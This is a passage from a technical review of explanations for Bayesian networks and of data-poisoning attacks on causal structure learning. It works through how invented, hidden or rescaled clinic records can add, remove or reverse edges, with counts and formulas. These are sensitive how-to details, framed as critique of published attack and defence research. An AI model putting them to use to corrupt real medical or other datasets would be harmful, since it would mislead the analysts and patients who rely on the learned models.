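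Recent work also uses language models in other ways. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the game of 20 Questions to study whether language-model agents can perform Bayesian inference themselves. *ANCHOR* (2026) has a language model propose the factors for a decision and then applies explicit Bayesian inference to them. It warns that hallucinated structure could carry over into the Bayesian model, and that unusual or adversarial inputs could produce confident but wrong results.

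### What users said they understood

Butz and colleagues asked 20 people from various professions to interpret explanations of a network about a homicide. Eight had never heard of Bayesian networks. The survey compared four methods:

- "Tree" showed arguments built from a support graph.
- "Scenario" added nodes for whole stories about the crime and showed how the evidence affected each one.
- "Table" was an earlier version of the incremental method.
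- "Language" described the most probable explanation in text.

Participants found the plain network and Scenario the easiest to understand. Eleven voted Table the most confusing, and 13 couldn't reach a conclusion from it. Eleven thought the plain network gave the most insight, compared with four for Scenario and three for Language. However, the network was originally built to demonstrate the Scenario method, which may have helped that method. Butz and colleagues state that they measured only participants' perception, so a confident participant could have misread the case.

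The journal version of this research, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), also describes its measure as perceived understanding. Nyberg and colleagues, however, say it compared users' performance as well as their views.

Sevilla and colleagues compared factor arguments with the incremental method and with a plain statement of the probability before and after the evidence. They describe this as an evaluation "in the medical domain", and *Novel Methods for Bayesian Networks Construction and Explanation using Natural Language*, a summary of Babakov's doctoral research, also describes the method as validated in that domain. The network used, the Chest Clinic, was medical, but the 25 participants were professional contacts of the researchers who worked in computer science and engineering. The researchers excluded four participants and obtained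 the following results.

| | Plain statement | Factor arguments | Incremental method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.83 | 2.93 |
| Helped me understand (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 4.10 | 3.15 |
| Votes for most helpful | 9 | 27 | 5 |

The advantage of factor arguments over both alternatives in the second row was statistically significant, but their difference from the plain statement in the first row was not. Most participants judged two cases each, so the votes weren't all independent. Sevilla and colleagues call for tests with medical experts and larger, realistic networks.

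One of their examples shows that such ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. A patient has an abnormal X-ray but isn't breathless, and together these findings raise the probability that she doesn't have bronchitis from 0.55 to 0.807. The factor argument presents both findings as evidence against bronchitis. But without the X-ray, the probability of no bronchitis is 0.847, so the X-ray is evidence for bronchitis. The incremental explanation lists only the lack of breathlessness and reports no significant conflicting evidence. A participant could find either explanation clear, yet be misled about the X-ray by the first and learn nothing about it from the second.

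Babakov and colleagues later tested factor arguments on a less specialised group. They analysed responses from 88 of their 124 participants, after removing people who had rushed, given poor answers or scored below four out of five on a quiz. Each participant saw one prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Before seeing the explanation, most found the prediction clear and justified but still wanted it explained. After seeing it, most agreed that the explanation was clear and had helped them understand.

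The study did not compare the explanation with an alternative or test what participants had learned. Their written comments were more critical. In one case, the picture showed that all the evidence together raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent, while the text described a single route that raised it "weakly". Several participants noticed the mismatch. Others asked why the program had grouped some facts together and not others.

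### What users could work out

Nyberg and colleagues measured understanding directly. They randomly assigned 124 people to see verbal explanations, visual ones, both or neither. The participants, recruited separately from those in Babakov's study, had all passed a short course on Bayesian networks and earned 25p for each correct answer.

The main questions concerned two small invented networks. In one, a sunscreen might affect a skin condition, and people who used it were also more likely to have visited a particular beach. According to the verbal explanation, learning that someone used the sunscreen greatly raised the probability of the condition by making a beach visit more likely, and slightly reduced it through the direct link between sunscreen and condition. These effects were +32 and −4 percentage points. The visual explanation used colour and animation to show the same two paths through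 the network.

Each number below shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were than for participants without explanations.

| Question | Verbal | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does this finding contribute? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How do two findings interact? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| How does a finding act through this route? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

All nine improvements were statistically significant, ranging from 0.21 to 0.51 extra marks per question, where a correct answer earned one mark. Using both formats was significantly better than visuals alone on the first type of question, and better than text alone on the third.

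However, participants could answer many of these questions by finding the right phrase or colour in the explanation. A fourth type of question required them to use what they had learned about a route to reason about a new finding, and no format significantly improved their answers to these questions. Nyberg and colleagues attribute this to the short training. The study shows that people can extract correct information from a good explanation, but gives no evidence that they can reason about changes the explanation doesn't describe. Participants also couldn't enter their own findings or open the probability tables, which ordinary software allows.

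### Trust and decisions

Most participants in Babakov and colleagues' study agreed that the explanation increased their trust in the prediction. Kyrimi and colleagues found no such effect in a stricter test. Sixteen clinicians each assessed the risk of coagulopathy in ten real trauma cases without help. They then saw the network's prediction for every case, but an explanation for only half. Their trust ratings were no higher with the explanation than without it (p = 0.82).

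The explanations resembled the clinicians' reasoning. In 71 per cent of responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings that the clinician called important. But the researchers didn't penalise explanations for listing extra findings, and a program that always selects at least half of the evidence has a good chance of passing this test.

The clinicians rated about 65 per cent of the explanations as clear. They liked the brief first level but found the third too wordy. One asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at level 1 but only "partially supporting" at level 3. Another asked whether a lactate reading of 4.5 would count against coagulopathy while one of 4.6 would count in favour of it.

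For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians rated the risk higher when they saw the explanation (p = 0.048). For other patients, the explanation didn't lower the clinicians' ratings (p = 0.98). Clinicians also didn't find the prediction significantly more useful with the explanation, and they planned the same treatment as before. Kyrimi and colleagues point out that the clinicians were very experienced and that trauma teams follow standard steps whatever the predicted risk. The explanation might have more influence on a junior doctor or in a less routine decision. Orlowska also surveyed ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, but her thesis concerns their perceptions and preferences.

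The researchers chose only cases that the network predicted correctly, so when an explanation raised a clinician's estimate for a patient with coagulopathy, the estimate improved. The same explanation attached to a wrong prediction might have made the clinician's judgement worse. A study would have to include wrong predictions to test whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice.

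## Adding or altering records to change the learned graph

Every explanation described so far starts from a finished network. But a clerk who can enter patients into the clinic's database can influence which network the program learns. The PC algorithm keeps or deletes each edge based on tests of patient counts, and some of those counts are very small.

### How five records can create an edge

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 records. In these, 100 patients have visited Asia and 650 have "either" = yes, meaning tuberculosis or lung cancer. If the two facts were unrelated, about 100 × 650 / 10,000 = 6.5 patients would have both. Suppose the records contain 7. With O for the observed count in each of the four cells of the table and E for the expected one, the chi-squared statistic is

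$$\chi^2=\sum_{\text{cells}}\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here the test statistic is 0.04. This is below 3.84, the threshold at the 5 per cent significance level, so the program treats the two variables as independent.

Now the clerk invents five patients with both. The expected counts are in brackets:

| | Either = yes | Either = no |
|---|---|---|
| Visited Asia | 12 (6.9) | 93 (98.1) |
| Did not visit | 643 (648.1) | 9,257 (9,251.9) |

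The statistic rises to 4.1, and the test now rejects independence between the two variables. Four invented patients would raise it only to 2.8. The first cell contributes 3.8 of the 4.1. Every cell differs from its expected count by about five patients, but the formula divides the squared difference by the expected count, which is only 6.9 in the first cell and hundreds or thousands in the others.

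For two unrelated yes/no variables with probabilities p and q in n records, the number of invented "yes, yes" records needed is roughly

$$k\approx\sqrt{\frac{3.84\,n\,p\,q}{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

This gives about 5 for the example, but about 200 if both variables are "yes" half the time, so rare combinations take fewer invented patients to fake. Collecting more data gives only limited protection, because k grows with the square root of n. A database four times as large needs twice as many invented patients, which is half the share of the records. A stricter test doesn't help much either. At the 0.1 per cent level the threshold is 10.8, and nine invented patients would be enough to pass it.

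If a pair fails this test, the PC algorithm keeps the edge for the moment but deletes it if any later test, with other variables known, finds independence. The version in the code archive of GeneNetwork, a genetics database, stops testing a pair after the first such result. To add a false edge, an attacker must therefore keep every test from finding independence, while removing a true edge requires only one test that finds it.

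The other columns of the invented records therefore matter. Suppose the clerk gives all five invented travellers tuberculosis. Everyone with tuberculosis has "either" = yes, whether or not they travelled, so the link disappears when the algorithm tests it with tuberculosis known. Giving some of them lung cancer doesn't solve the problem, because the textbook algorithm can also test the pair with both diseases known, which fixes the value of "either". The false edge can survive that test only if some invented patients contradict the definition, for example by having "either" = yes and neither disease, and anyone who compared the three columns would find those patients.

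### The attacks on the Chest Clinic network

Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber Attacks Against the PC Learning Algorithm*, tried such attacks on 10,000 records simulated from the Chest Clinic network. They used the commercial program Hugin, which runs its own variant of the PC algorithm, with a 5 per cent significance level. The graph Hugin learned from the clean records was not equivalent to the true one, so they measured the damage against the learned graph.

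What they call a model invalidation attack succeeds if the new graph is no longer Markov equivalent to the old one. Their targeted attacks add or remove particular edges. By default, they let the attacker add records amounting to at most 5 per cent of the data.

To add an edge, they tabulated the counts for the two variables and added records to the cell with the largest contribution to the chi-squared statistic. To remove one, they changed values in existing records to move them from the cell with the largest contribution to the cell with the smallest. The following year, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* (Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues, 2019) repeated the invalidation attacks on 20,000 simulated records.

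| Change to the learned graph | Cost in 10,000 records (2018) | Cost in 20,000 records (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Add visit to Asia – either | 3 added | 7 added |
| Add tuberculosis – lung cancer | 8 added | 4 added |
| Add bronchitis – lung cancer | 13 added | 7 added |
| Add smoking – either | 40 added | 21 added |
| Add smoking – dyspnoea | 74 added | 67 added |
| Remove visit to Asia – tuberculosis | 3 altered | 3 altered |

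The last row is easy to check in 10,000 records with the network's exact proportions. The evidence for the edge is that 5 of the 100 travellers have tuberculosis, about four more than chance would predict, which gives a statistic of 15.4. Changing two of those five records to healthy patients who never travelled lowers the statistic to 4.1, just above the threshold. Changing three lowers it to 1.1, and the edge disappears.

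The edge between bronchitis and lung cancer better illustrates what the later tests require. With clean data, the algorithm deletes this edge when it tests the pair with smoking known. It computes one statistic for smokers and another for non-smokers, adds them, and compares the total with 5.99, the threshold for two groups.

With exact proportions, only 15 non-smokers have both diseases. Inventing 12 more brings the total to 5.3, and inventing 13 brings it to 6.2. But 300 smokers have both diseases, so an attacker who invents smokers instead needs 77. Alsuwat and colleagues happened to report 13 as well, although their simulated records won't have had exactly these proportions, and the edge must also survive other tests.

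Their own experiments also showed that the number of records needed depends heavily on the kind of record. Linking smoking to dyspnoea took 74 records of breathless smokers, 272 of breathless non-smokers, 1,120 of smokers who weren't breathless, or 1,701 of non-smokers who weren't breathless. The last two are well over the limit of 5 per cent, or 500 records.

Alsuwat and colleagues attribute the differences to each cell's contribution to the chi-squared statistic. The order also follows from how common each combination is once the other causes of breathlessness are known. Among patients with no bronchitis and "either" = no, the network's proportions give 178 breathless smokers, 343 breathless non-smokers, 1,603 smokers who aren't breathless and 3,086 non-smokers who aren't.

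Alsuwat and colleagues found that adding eight invented patients was enough to link tuberculosis to lung cancer in the learned graph, but the algorithm behaved unstably when they added 17. An attacker who adds too many records may cause unintended changes, which could draw attention to the intended one.

### What a new edge does to the equivalence class

Adding an edge across a chain or a fork need not create a new v-structure, although Alsuwat and colleagues argue that it must. Their learned graph contains the chain smoking → lung cancer → either. If the attack adds an arrow from smoking to "either", then "either" has smoking and lung cancer as parents. Because an edge joins those parents, the collider is "shielded" and doesn't count as a v-structure. Any three variables that are all joined to one another by arrows, without a cycle, contain a shielded collider like this.

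The attack still succeeds by its own standard, because equivalent graphs must connect the same pairs of variables, so adding any edge changes the equivalence class. The new arrow may also create a v-structure with a variable outside the chain. Here it creates smoking → either ← tuberculosis, which is a v-structure because smoking and tuberculosis have no edge between them.

The attack on tuberculosis and lung cancer instead destroys a v-structure. The two were unjoined parents of "either", and a new edge between them shields that collider. The PC algorithm uses v-structures to direct arrows, so losing one can reverse arrows elsewhere in the graph.

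### Ranking edges by link strength

An attacker with a large network would want to know which edges are easiest to change before trying them all. Alsuwat, Valtorta and Farkas (2018), in *How to Generate the Network you Want with the PC Learning Algorithm*, define a "link strength" for this purpose. Suppose an arrow runs from X to Y. For each value of X, the program counts the n records with that value and the y records among them with a given value of Y. After adding imaginary records α and β, it has a beta distribution for the probability of that value of Y. This is the two-valued case of the Dirichlet distribution used to fill in the tables. The link strength is the height of the distribution at its mean, taken at whichever combination of values makes it lowest:

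$$L(X\to Y)=\min_{\text{combinations}} f\!\left(\frac{y+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}\right),\qquad f=\text{density of Beta}(y+\alpha,\;n-y+\beta)$$

A distribution based on few records is wide and low, so a low link strength indicates a part of the model based on few cases. With one imaginary patient added for each value, 5 cases of tuberculosis among 100 travellers give a peak height of about 17, and 99 cases among 9,900 non-travellers give about 400. The arrow's strength is the smaller height, 17. In their simulated records, Alsuwat and colleagues obtained 14.8 for this arrow, the lowest of the eight arrows. The highest was 129.3.

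The weakest edge was indeed easy to remove, requiring only three altered records. For adding edges, they propose the opposite rule, that the candidate with the highest link strength is the "most believable". The edge between bronchitis and lung cancer ranked first of five candidates and took 13 records to add, but another candidate, the edge between tuberculosis and lung cancer, took only 8. In the 2019 experiments these edges took 7 and 4 records, so both times the top-ranked edge was not the easiest to add.

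Link strength measures how many records a probability is based on, not whether the two variables are related. In 10,000 records, two unrelated variables that are each "yes" half the time would have a link strength of about 56. Smoking and bronchitis, which are strongly related, would score about 58. A high score for a missing edge mostly means that all the relevant combinations are common, and common combinations are hard to fake. There is also no clear reason why a doctor would find such an edge more believable. The measure is more useful to a defender, who could use a low score to decide which records to check by hand.

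### Making smoking look harmless to the lungs

In the targeted attack, Alsuwat and colleagues wanted the learned graph to show smoking as a cause of breathlessness but not of lung cancer. Their procedure learns the graph from the clean data and ranks its edges. The attacker then chooses which edges to add or delete. For each chosen edge, the procedure runs the routine for adding or deleting it, and stops if the number of added records exceeds the limit.

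Deleting the edge between smoking and lung cancer took 114 altered records. Starting from that altered data, adding an edge between smoking and dyspnoea took another 74. In total, the attack involved 188 records, slightly under 2 per cent of the final dataset.

The first independence test should require more than 114 changes. With the network's exact proportions, 500 of 5,000 smokers have lung cancer, compared with 50 of 5,000 non-smokers. Even the most efficient change, relabeling smokers with cancer as non-smokers, has to be made about 215 times before smoking and cancer pass as independent when no other variables are considered. One of the later tests may have deleted the edge instead.

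The attack also may not have produced the causal story they wanted. They describe the goal as an arrow from smoking to dyspnoea, but they report success with an arrow from dyspnoea to smoking. A doctor would see at once that breathlessness doesn't make people smoke. An attacker who wants a particular causal story has to plan for the edge's direction as well as its presence.

The missing edge could do harm whatever happened to the other arrow. Removing only the link from smoking to lung cancer lowers the network's cancer probability for a smoker with an abnormal X-ray from 0.65 to 0.49. At the clinic with a threshold of 0.5, she wouldn't get a biopsy.

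### Spreading the invented patients over several batches

Clinics may retrain their models as they add records. If a new batch changes the graph, someone may inspect it. Alsuwat and colleagues therefore studied what they call long-duration attacks, in which the attacker spreads the malicious records over several batches, and proposed a way to detect them.

They started with 12,000 clean records and divided another 8,000 into four batches of 2,000. The attacker mixed invented or altered records into the batches, and the defender relearned the graph after each batch. All six changes in the table above succeeded again, with the same total number of corrupt records as when the attacker added them all at once.

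In three of the six attacks, the final batch, which triggered the change, contained no corrupt records. One of these attacks added an edge between a visit to Asia and "either", another added an edge between tuberculosis and lung cancer, and the third removed the edge between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis.

Once the database contains invented records, ordinary sampling variation in a genuine batch can be enough to add a false edge. Suppose that after three batches the database holds 18,000 patients, and 16 of them, some invented, have both tuberculosis and lung cancer. About 10 would be expected by chance. The statistic is 3.4, and the graph hasn't changed. The last batch is genuine and happens to include two patients with both diseases, when about one would be expected. The statistic rises to 4.0, and the false edge appears.

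Alsuwat and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they conclude that the defender cannot find what caused the change. The invented patients are still in the database, and a defender who kept the earlier batches separate could relearn the graph without each one in turn. But a defender who inspects only the batch that changed the graph will find nothing wrong with it.

Waiting is risky for the attacker because he can't control the genuine records that arrive in the meantime, and they could just as easily move the statistic away from the threshold. He can respond by adding more records to the next batch, but only if he knows what the clinic has received.

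### How far the results apply

All of these counts come from simulated records of one network with eight variables, and they depend heavily on which records the simulation produces. By the square-root rule, doubling the data should raise the number of changes needed to add an unrelated edge by about 40 per cent, but in the two sets of experiments the number fell for four of the five added edges. Removing the edge between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis should take six alterations in 20,000 records with exact proportions, but it took three in the simulated records. Repeating each attack on many simulated datasets would give a range, which would be much more informative than a single number.

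Chance may account for part of the effect attributed to the attacker. At the 5 per cent level, about one in twenty tests on unrelated variables finds a link even without an attacker. Some pairs in any dataset will be close to the threshold by chance, and the smallest counts in the table may come from such pairs. This is still a weakness, because an attacker who can see the data will look for those pairs.

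An attacker needs to see the data to work out exactly how many records to add. In 2019, Alsuwat and colleagues explicitly assumed that the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the training records, and they made the corrupt records by hand for each experiment. In the example with 100 travellers, the clerk knew that five invented patients were enough because he could see that seven real ones had both properties. If only two had, he would have needed eleven. An outsider who didn't know the counts could add a dozen to be safe, so the attack would take more invented patients but would still be possible. He would face a bigger obstacle if he didn't know which variables the clinic records or couldn't get a dozen patients into the database.

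Later work by the same group hasn't removed these limits. In the journal version, *Adversarial data poisoning attacks against the PC learning algorithm* (2020), Alsuwat and colleagues look for the fewest additions, deletions and substitutions that will remove, add or reverse one link in the learned graph. Emad Alsuwat also examined a second learning algorithm, LCD, which like PC relies on independence tests. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Latent Variables in Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alzahrani, Alsuwat and Alsuwat, 2024) still used the Chest Clinic network six years after the first attacks.

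Other researchers have tested a wider range of learners, but against accidental faults in the data. Cinquini, Makhlouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Bias Injection Technique to Assess the Resilience of Causal Discovery Methods*, added bias to data to test how well such methods withstand it. *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data* (2020) found that results on clean synthetic data may overstate real-world performance by 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Methods that score whole graphs generally did better than those based on independence tests. These results don't measure security, because random noise is much less damaging than records chosen to do the most harm.

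Altered data can also mislead scoring methods. As *Effective and efficient structure learning with pruning and model averaging strategies* (2021) points out, the search will miss the true graph if that graph scores poorly on the data, and either noise or deliberate changes to the data can cause this.

A rough calculation suggests that such methods would make a false edge harder to add, but still feasible. In the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common score, the fit is the logarithm of the data's probability, and the penalty is half the logarithm of the number of records for each number in the tables. An arrow between two yes/no variables with no other parents adds one number, so with 10,000 records it must improve the fit by more than 4.6 to be worth including. An arrow between the visit to Asia and "either" improves the fit by 4.5 with nine invented patients and by 5.3 with ten.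 The attacker therefore needs ten, compared with five to pass the first test of the PC algorithm. The search might still reject the arrow once "either" has the two diseases as parents, for the same reason that the PC algorithm would.

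## Hiding or rescaling true data to change the learned graph

A clinic can protect its database from invented patients by having each laboratory cryptographically sign every result, so that the analyst can check that a value in the database is the one the laboratory sent. But a signature on one value doesn't show whether others are missing. If a clerk blanks out a diagnosis, an auditor who checks the remaining entries will find them all correct.

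A signature also doesn't protect a genuine measurement after the check. Some learning programs draw an arrow in one direction if a variable is in litres and in the opposite direction if it is in millilitres, so an attacker can change the graph by choosing the units.

### Hiding values from an analyst who expects innocent gaps

*Variable selection and manipulation with missing data* (Koyuncu, 2024) studies adversarial missingness as a way to conceal causal links. The attacker can blank out entries but can't change or invent any. *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2026) points out that blanking out entries preserves facts that hold in every true record, such as women having no prostate-specific antigen. False records often break such rules. Some of the clerk's invented travellers had to break one for the false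 edge to "either" to last.

The original attacks target full-information maximum likelihood, a method of handling blanks that picks the model that makes the visible part of each record most probable. It works if the missingness is "ignorable", which roughly means that the chance of a blank depends only on values that are still visible. For example, this condition holds if doctors test fewer non-smokers for cancer and the analyst can see who smokes. A clerk who hides diagnoses because they are positive violates it. *Structure Learning Under Missing Data* warns that existing learning algorithms can go wrong even without an attacker when values are systematically missing.

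An auditor may also check the finished model, for instance by comparing its predictions or its overall cancer rate with other information. The attacker therefore faces an indistinguishability constraint, meaning that the false model should be as hard as possible to tell from the true one, apart from the missing arrow.

### The two stages of the attack

First, the attacker chooses a false model. If p is the true distribution, he looks for the closest distribution q that fits the graph he wants the analyst to learn:

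$$q=\arg\min_{q'\ \text{fits the false graph}}\ \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q'(x)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the attacker only wants to delete an arrow from a Bayesian network, the solution is to average the table of the variable that loses a parent over that parent's values and leave every other table unchanged. Without the arrow from smoking, lung cancer has a probability of 0.055 for everyone.

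Second, he decides at random which records to leave complete, with a probability set by the ratio of the false distribution to the true one:

$$P(\text{leave complete}\mid x)=c\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The constant c keeps the probability from exceeding 1. It can differ between groups the analyst can still tell apart, such as smokers and non-smokers. Complete records of type x originally appeared in proportion to p(x), so within each group they now appear in proportion to q(x), as the false model predicts.

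Suppose the clinic has 10,000 records in the network's exact proportions, and for now consider only smoking and lung cancer. Among smokers, the ratio of false to true probability is 0.055/0.10 = 0.55 for cancer and 0.945/0.90 = 1.05 for no cancer. Dividing both by the larger ratio, 1.05, gives the fractions of diagnoses to leave visible, 0.52 and 1. The clerk therefore hides the diagnosis of about 48 per cent of the smokers with cancer and none of the other smokers. Among non-smokers, the ratios are 5.5 and 0.95, so he leaves every cancer diagnosis visible and hides about 83 per cent of the negative results.

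| | Cancer recorded | No cancer recorded | Result hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers, before | 500 | 4,500 | 0 |
| Smokers, after | 262 | 4,500 | 238 |
| Non-smokers, before | 50 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Non-smokers, after | 50 | 859 | 4,091 |

In both groups, 5.5 per cent of the visible results are now positive, so the correlation has disappeared.

An honest clinic could have produced the same table if smoking had no effect on cancer and doctors recorded a result for 95 per cent of smokers but only 18 per cent of non-smokers. Cancer would then appear in 5.5 per cent of the recorded results in each group, and the missingness would be ignorable. No statistical test of these two columns can distinguish that clinic from the one with the dishonest clerk.

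### What the attacker has to give up

This version hides 43 per cent of the cancer results, and an analyst might reject a column with so many blanks. The clerk could instead hide only 455 of the 500 positive results among smokers, or 4.5 per cent of the column. Both groups would then have a visible cancer rate of about 1 per cent. But the clinic's overall rate would also appear to be 1 per cent instead of 5.5, and an auditor who knew how many patients had received cancer treatment would notice. To get the pair past the first test of the PC algorithm, the clerk would have to hide 435 results, about twice the 215 he would have to alter.

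The other columns are a bigger problem because they can reveal the hidden diagnosis. If "either" is yes and the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, the patient must have lung cancer. Even without that column, about 15 per cent of smokers have an abnormal X-ray, compared with 7 per cent of non-smokers, whereas the false model predicts 11 per cent for both. For the visible data to match the false model, the true and false models must give the same probabilities for everything left visible in the incomplete records. The clerk would therefore have to blank out lung cancer, "either", the X-ray and dyspnoea together, which is half of each affected record.

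The result also depends on how the analyst handles blanks. In the two-column example, an analyst who discards incomplete records would still find no link between smoking and cancer, but 84 per cent of the remaining patients would be smokers, compared with half of all the clinic's patients. Filling each blank with the average visible cancer rate would conceal the link without changing the share of smokers. A program that predicts each missing value from the rest of the record might recover part of the link if the X-rays were still visible, because it would fill in many of the hidden results as positive.

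### Experiments with hidden values

Koyuncu's guarantee is asymptotic, so it applies exactly only with unlimited data. For finite datasets, he developed attacks that learn which values to hide, and he reports that they obscured the targeted causal links in various experiments. Koyuncu and colleagues later acknowledged that these attacks have a narrow scope. The attacks assume that the variables are jointly Gaussian and that the analyst uses full-information maximum likelihood. The Chest Clinic's yes/no variables violate the first assumption, although the example above shows that the same principle works for them.

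The 2026 experiments drop both assumptions but attack regression models, not Bayesian networks. They are still relevant to learned graphs because making a predictor look irrelevant in a regression resembles removing a parent from a node. The attacker's program assigns each value a probability of being hidden, estimates the model the analyst would learn, and adjusts the probabilities to bring that model closer to the false one. It also adds a penalty for each hidden value.

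In one illustration, hiding one feature in 8.4 per cent of the records made its coefficient statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.688). The classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.4 per cent, so an auditor checking it would have had little reason for suspicion.

Koyuncu and colleagues then attacked one highly significant feature in each of four real datasets on wine quality, German credit, Californian housing and diabetes. An attack succeeded if the feature's average p-value rose above 0.05. Most attacks hid between 4.5 and 18.1 per cent of the feature's values, but one on the housing data needed 40.2 per cent. Every attack succeeded when the attacker knew how the analyst would handle the missing values. Hiding the same share of values at random never succeeded.

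Results were mixed when the attacker guessed wrong about how the analyst handled missing values. Attacks designed for an analyst who discards incomplete records generally also worked on one who fills blanks with the average, but attacks designed for filling with the average often failed when the analyst discarded incomplete records. Attacks were least effective against MICE, a standard program that predicts missing values from the other variables. It protected the targeted feature in the housing and wine data but not in the German credit data.

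A second set of experiments measured the effect of birth weight on infant mortality in twins. The heavier twins had a mortality rate 1.61 percentage points lower than the lighter twins, and the attacker wanted the analyst to conclude that it was 10 points higher. He could hide only the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain. In some runs he controlled only part of the dataset, as might happen if a clinic combined records from several hospitals. The table gives the estimated effects, in percentage points, when the analyst replaced the hidden values with averages. TARNet and T-Net are neural networks, and a causal forest combines many decision trees.

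| Records controlled | Share of values hidden in the two columns | Linear model | TARNet | T-Net | Causal forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2% | 9.9 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 75% | 11.1% | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 24.3% | 6.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 2.3 | 1.6 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Koyuncu and colleagues conclude that the attack consistently produced inflated estimates with the wrong sign. The one exception in the table is T-Net with a quarter of the records under attack, where the estimate had the right sign and was close to the true value. That may be partly luck, since T-Net's estimates under random blanking ranged from −1.7 to −4.7. An attacker with limited access also has to be more conspicuous. When he controlled half or a quarter of the records, he hid about half of the values he could reach in the two columns.

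An analyst who suspects that the blanks aren't ignorable can use a method that doesn't assume they are. *Discovering Linear Non-Gaussian Models for All Categories of Missing Data (Student Abstract)* proposes an algorithm that can recover the true graph even when the chance of a blank depends on the hidden value, if the effects are linear and the noise isn't Gaussian. Assumptions like these can help because a false model that explains the visible data may violate them. They don't help with the smoking and cancer table, where the honest explanation is an ordinary pair of yes/no variables.

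### Why a change of units can reverse an arrow

An attacker who can't hide anything may still be able to choose the scale of the measurements. This works against a family of learners that became popular after *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018) introduced NOTEARS. Earlier scoring methods changed one arrow at a time. NOTEARS treats the strengths of all possible arrows as a table of numbers, W, and adjusts them together to minimise

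$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert X-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1\qquad\text{subject to } h(W)=0$$

X is the data, with n records. The first term measures the squared error in predicting each variable from its parents, and the second penalises strong or numerous arrows. The function h is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles.

In simulations, NOTEARS recovered 20-variable graphs from 1,000 records, and with the penalty it could recover them even from 20. These results were surprisingly good because Markov-equivalent graphs generally fit data with linear effects and Gaussian noise equally well.

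Squared error depends on the units, however. Consider two variables A and B with correlation ρ, and ignore the penalty. A variable without a parent contributes its whole variance to the error, while a variable with a parent contributes only the part that the parent can't predict. The two possible arrows therefore have these errors:

$$A\to B:\ \operatorname{Var}(A)+(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(B)\qquad\quad B\to A:\ \operatorname{Var}(B)+(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(A)$$

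The first is smaller exactly when B has the larger variance. The arrow always points to the variable with the larger variance, whichever one is the cause.

Suppose a clinic records how many cigarettes its patients smoke a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and their lung capacity, with a standard deviation of 800 millilitres. The correlation is −0.5. The error is about 480,100 for an arrow from smoking to lung capacity and 640,075 for the reverse, so the learner chooses the first arrow, which is correct. Converting lung capacity to litres keeps every measurement accurate but reduces its standard deviation to 0.8. The errors become 100.5 and 75.6, so the learner wrongly chooses the arrow from lung capacity to smoking.

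NOTEARS is designed for continuous variables, but the same thing would happen to the Chest Clinic's yes/no variables if someone coded them as 0 and 1. The variance would be 0.25 for smoking and 0.05 for lung cancer, so an arrow between the two would run from cancer to smoking. Coding cancer as 0 and 10 instead would reverse the arrow.

The PC algorithm doesn't have this weakness, because changing the units of a variable doesn't change its correlations with the others. A Gaussian likelihood score that estimates a separate noise variance for each variable is also unaffected.

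### Good benchmark results and attacks on them

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that the usual simulations had let these learners infer the direction of the arrows from the variables' variances. Each variable in a simulated network typically inherits variation from its parents and adds its own noise, so variances tend to grow along the arrows. They measured this with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from, counting ties as half. Varsortability was high on commonly simulated graphs, and a simple baseline that exploited it matched the learners' performance. In real data, the order of the variances may depend only on the choice of units.

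Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, turned this into an attack. The attacker picks a target graph and multiplies each variable by a constant, so that every variable has a larger variance than its parents in that graph. Seng and colleagues tested the attack on simulated chains, forks and colliders with three variables and 10,000 records each. The attack always worked when the attacker could rescale any variable.

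But the attacker can't choose any graph they like, because rescaling doesn't change which variables depend on which. Suppose the true graph is the chain A → B → C. If the variances decrease from A to C, NOTEARS returns the reversed chain. If B has the smallest variance, it returns the fork A ← B → C. Both are Markov equivalent to the true graph, so they do harm only when someone treats the arrows as causes and uses them to decide what to change.

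If B has the largest variance, both arrows point to it. But a collider would make A and C independent, which they aren't, so NOTEARS adds an edge between them. The resulting graph implies no independences, so it is no longer equivalent to the true one.

The attack is much less reliable when the attacker can rescale only one variable. Seng and colleagues found that such an attacker could reverse a chain in at most 35 per cent of cases. Without the penalty, the success rate fell from 35 per cent at a rescaling factor of 2 to 19 per cent at a factor of 10. With the strongest penalty (λ = 1), the attack never worked. Reversing the whole chain normally requires the variances to fall at both steps, and rescaling an end variable affects only one of those steps.

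Seng and colleagues also conjecture that the reversed chain has a smaller error than the true one whenever the first variable has a larger variance than the last. This follows from the error formula if the two neighbouring pairs are equally correlated, but it can fail if they aren't. For example, with variances of 2.1, 1 and 2, and squared correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, the error is 3.2 for the true chain and 3.99 for the reversed one. They had no general proofs for larger graphs, and their experiments used no more than three variables.

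### Does standardising the data solve the problem?

Standardising the data, by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, stops this attack from affecting the result. Every variable then has a variance of 1, whatever units the attacker chose.

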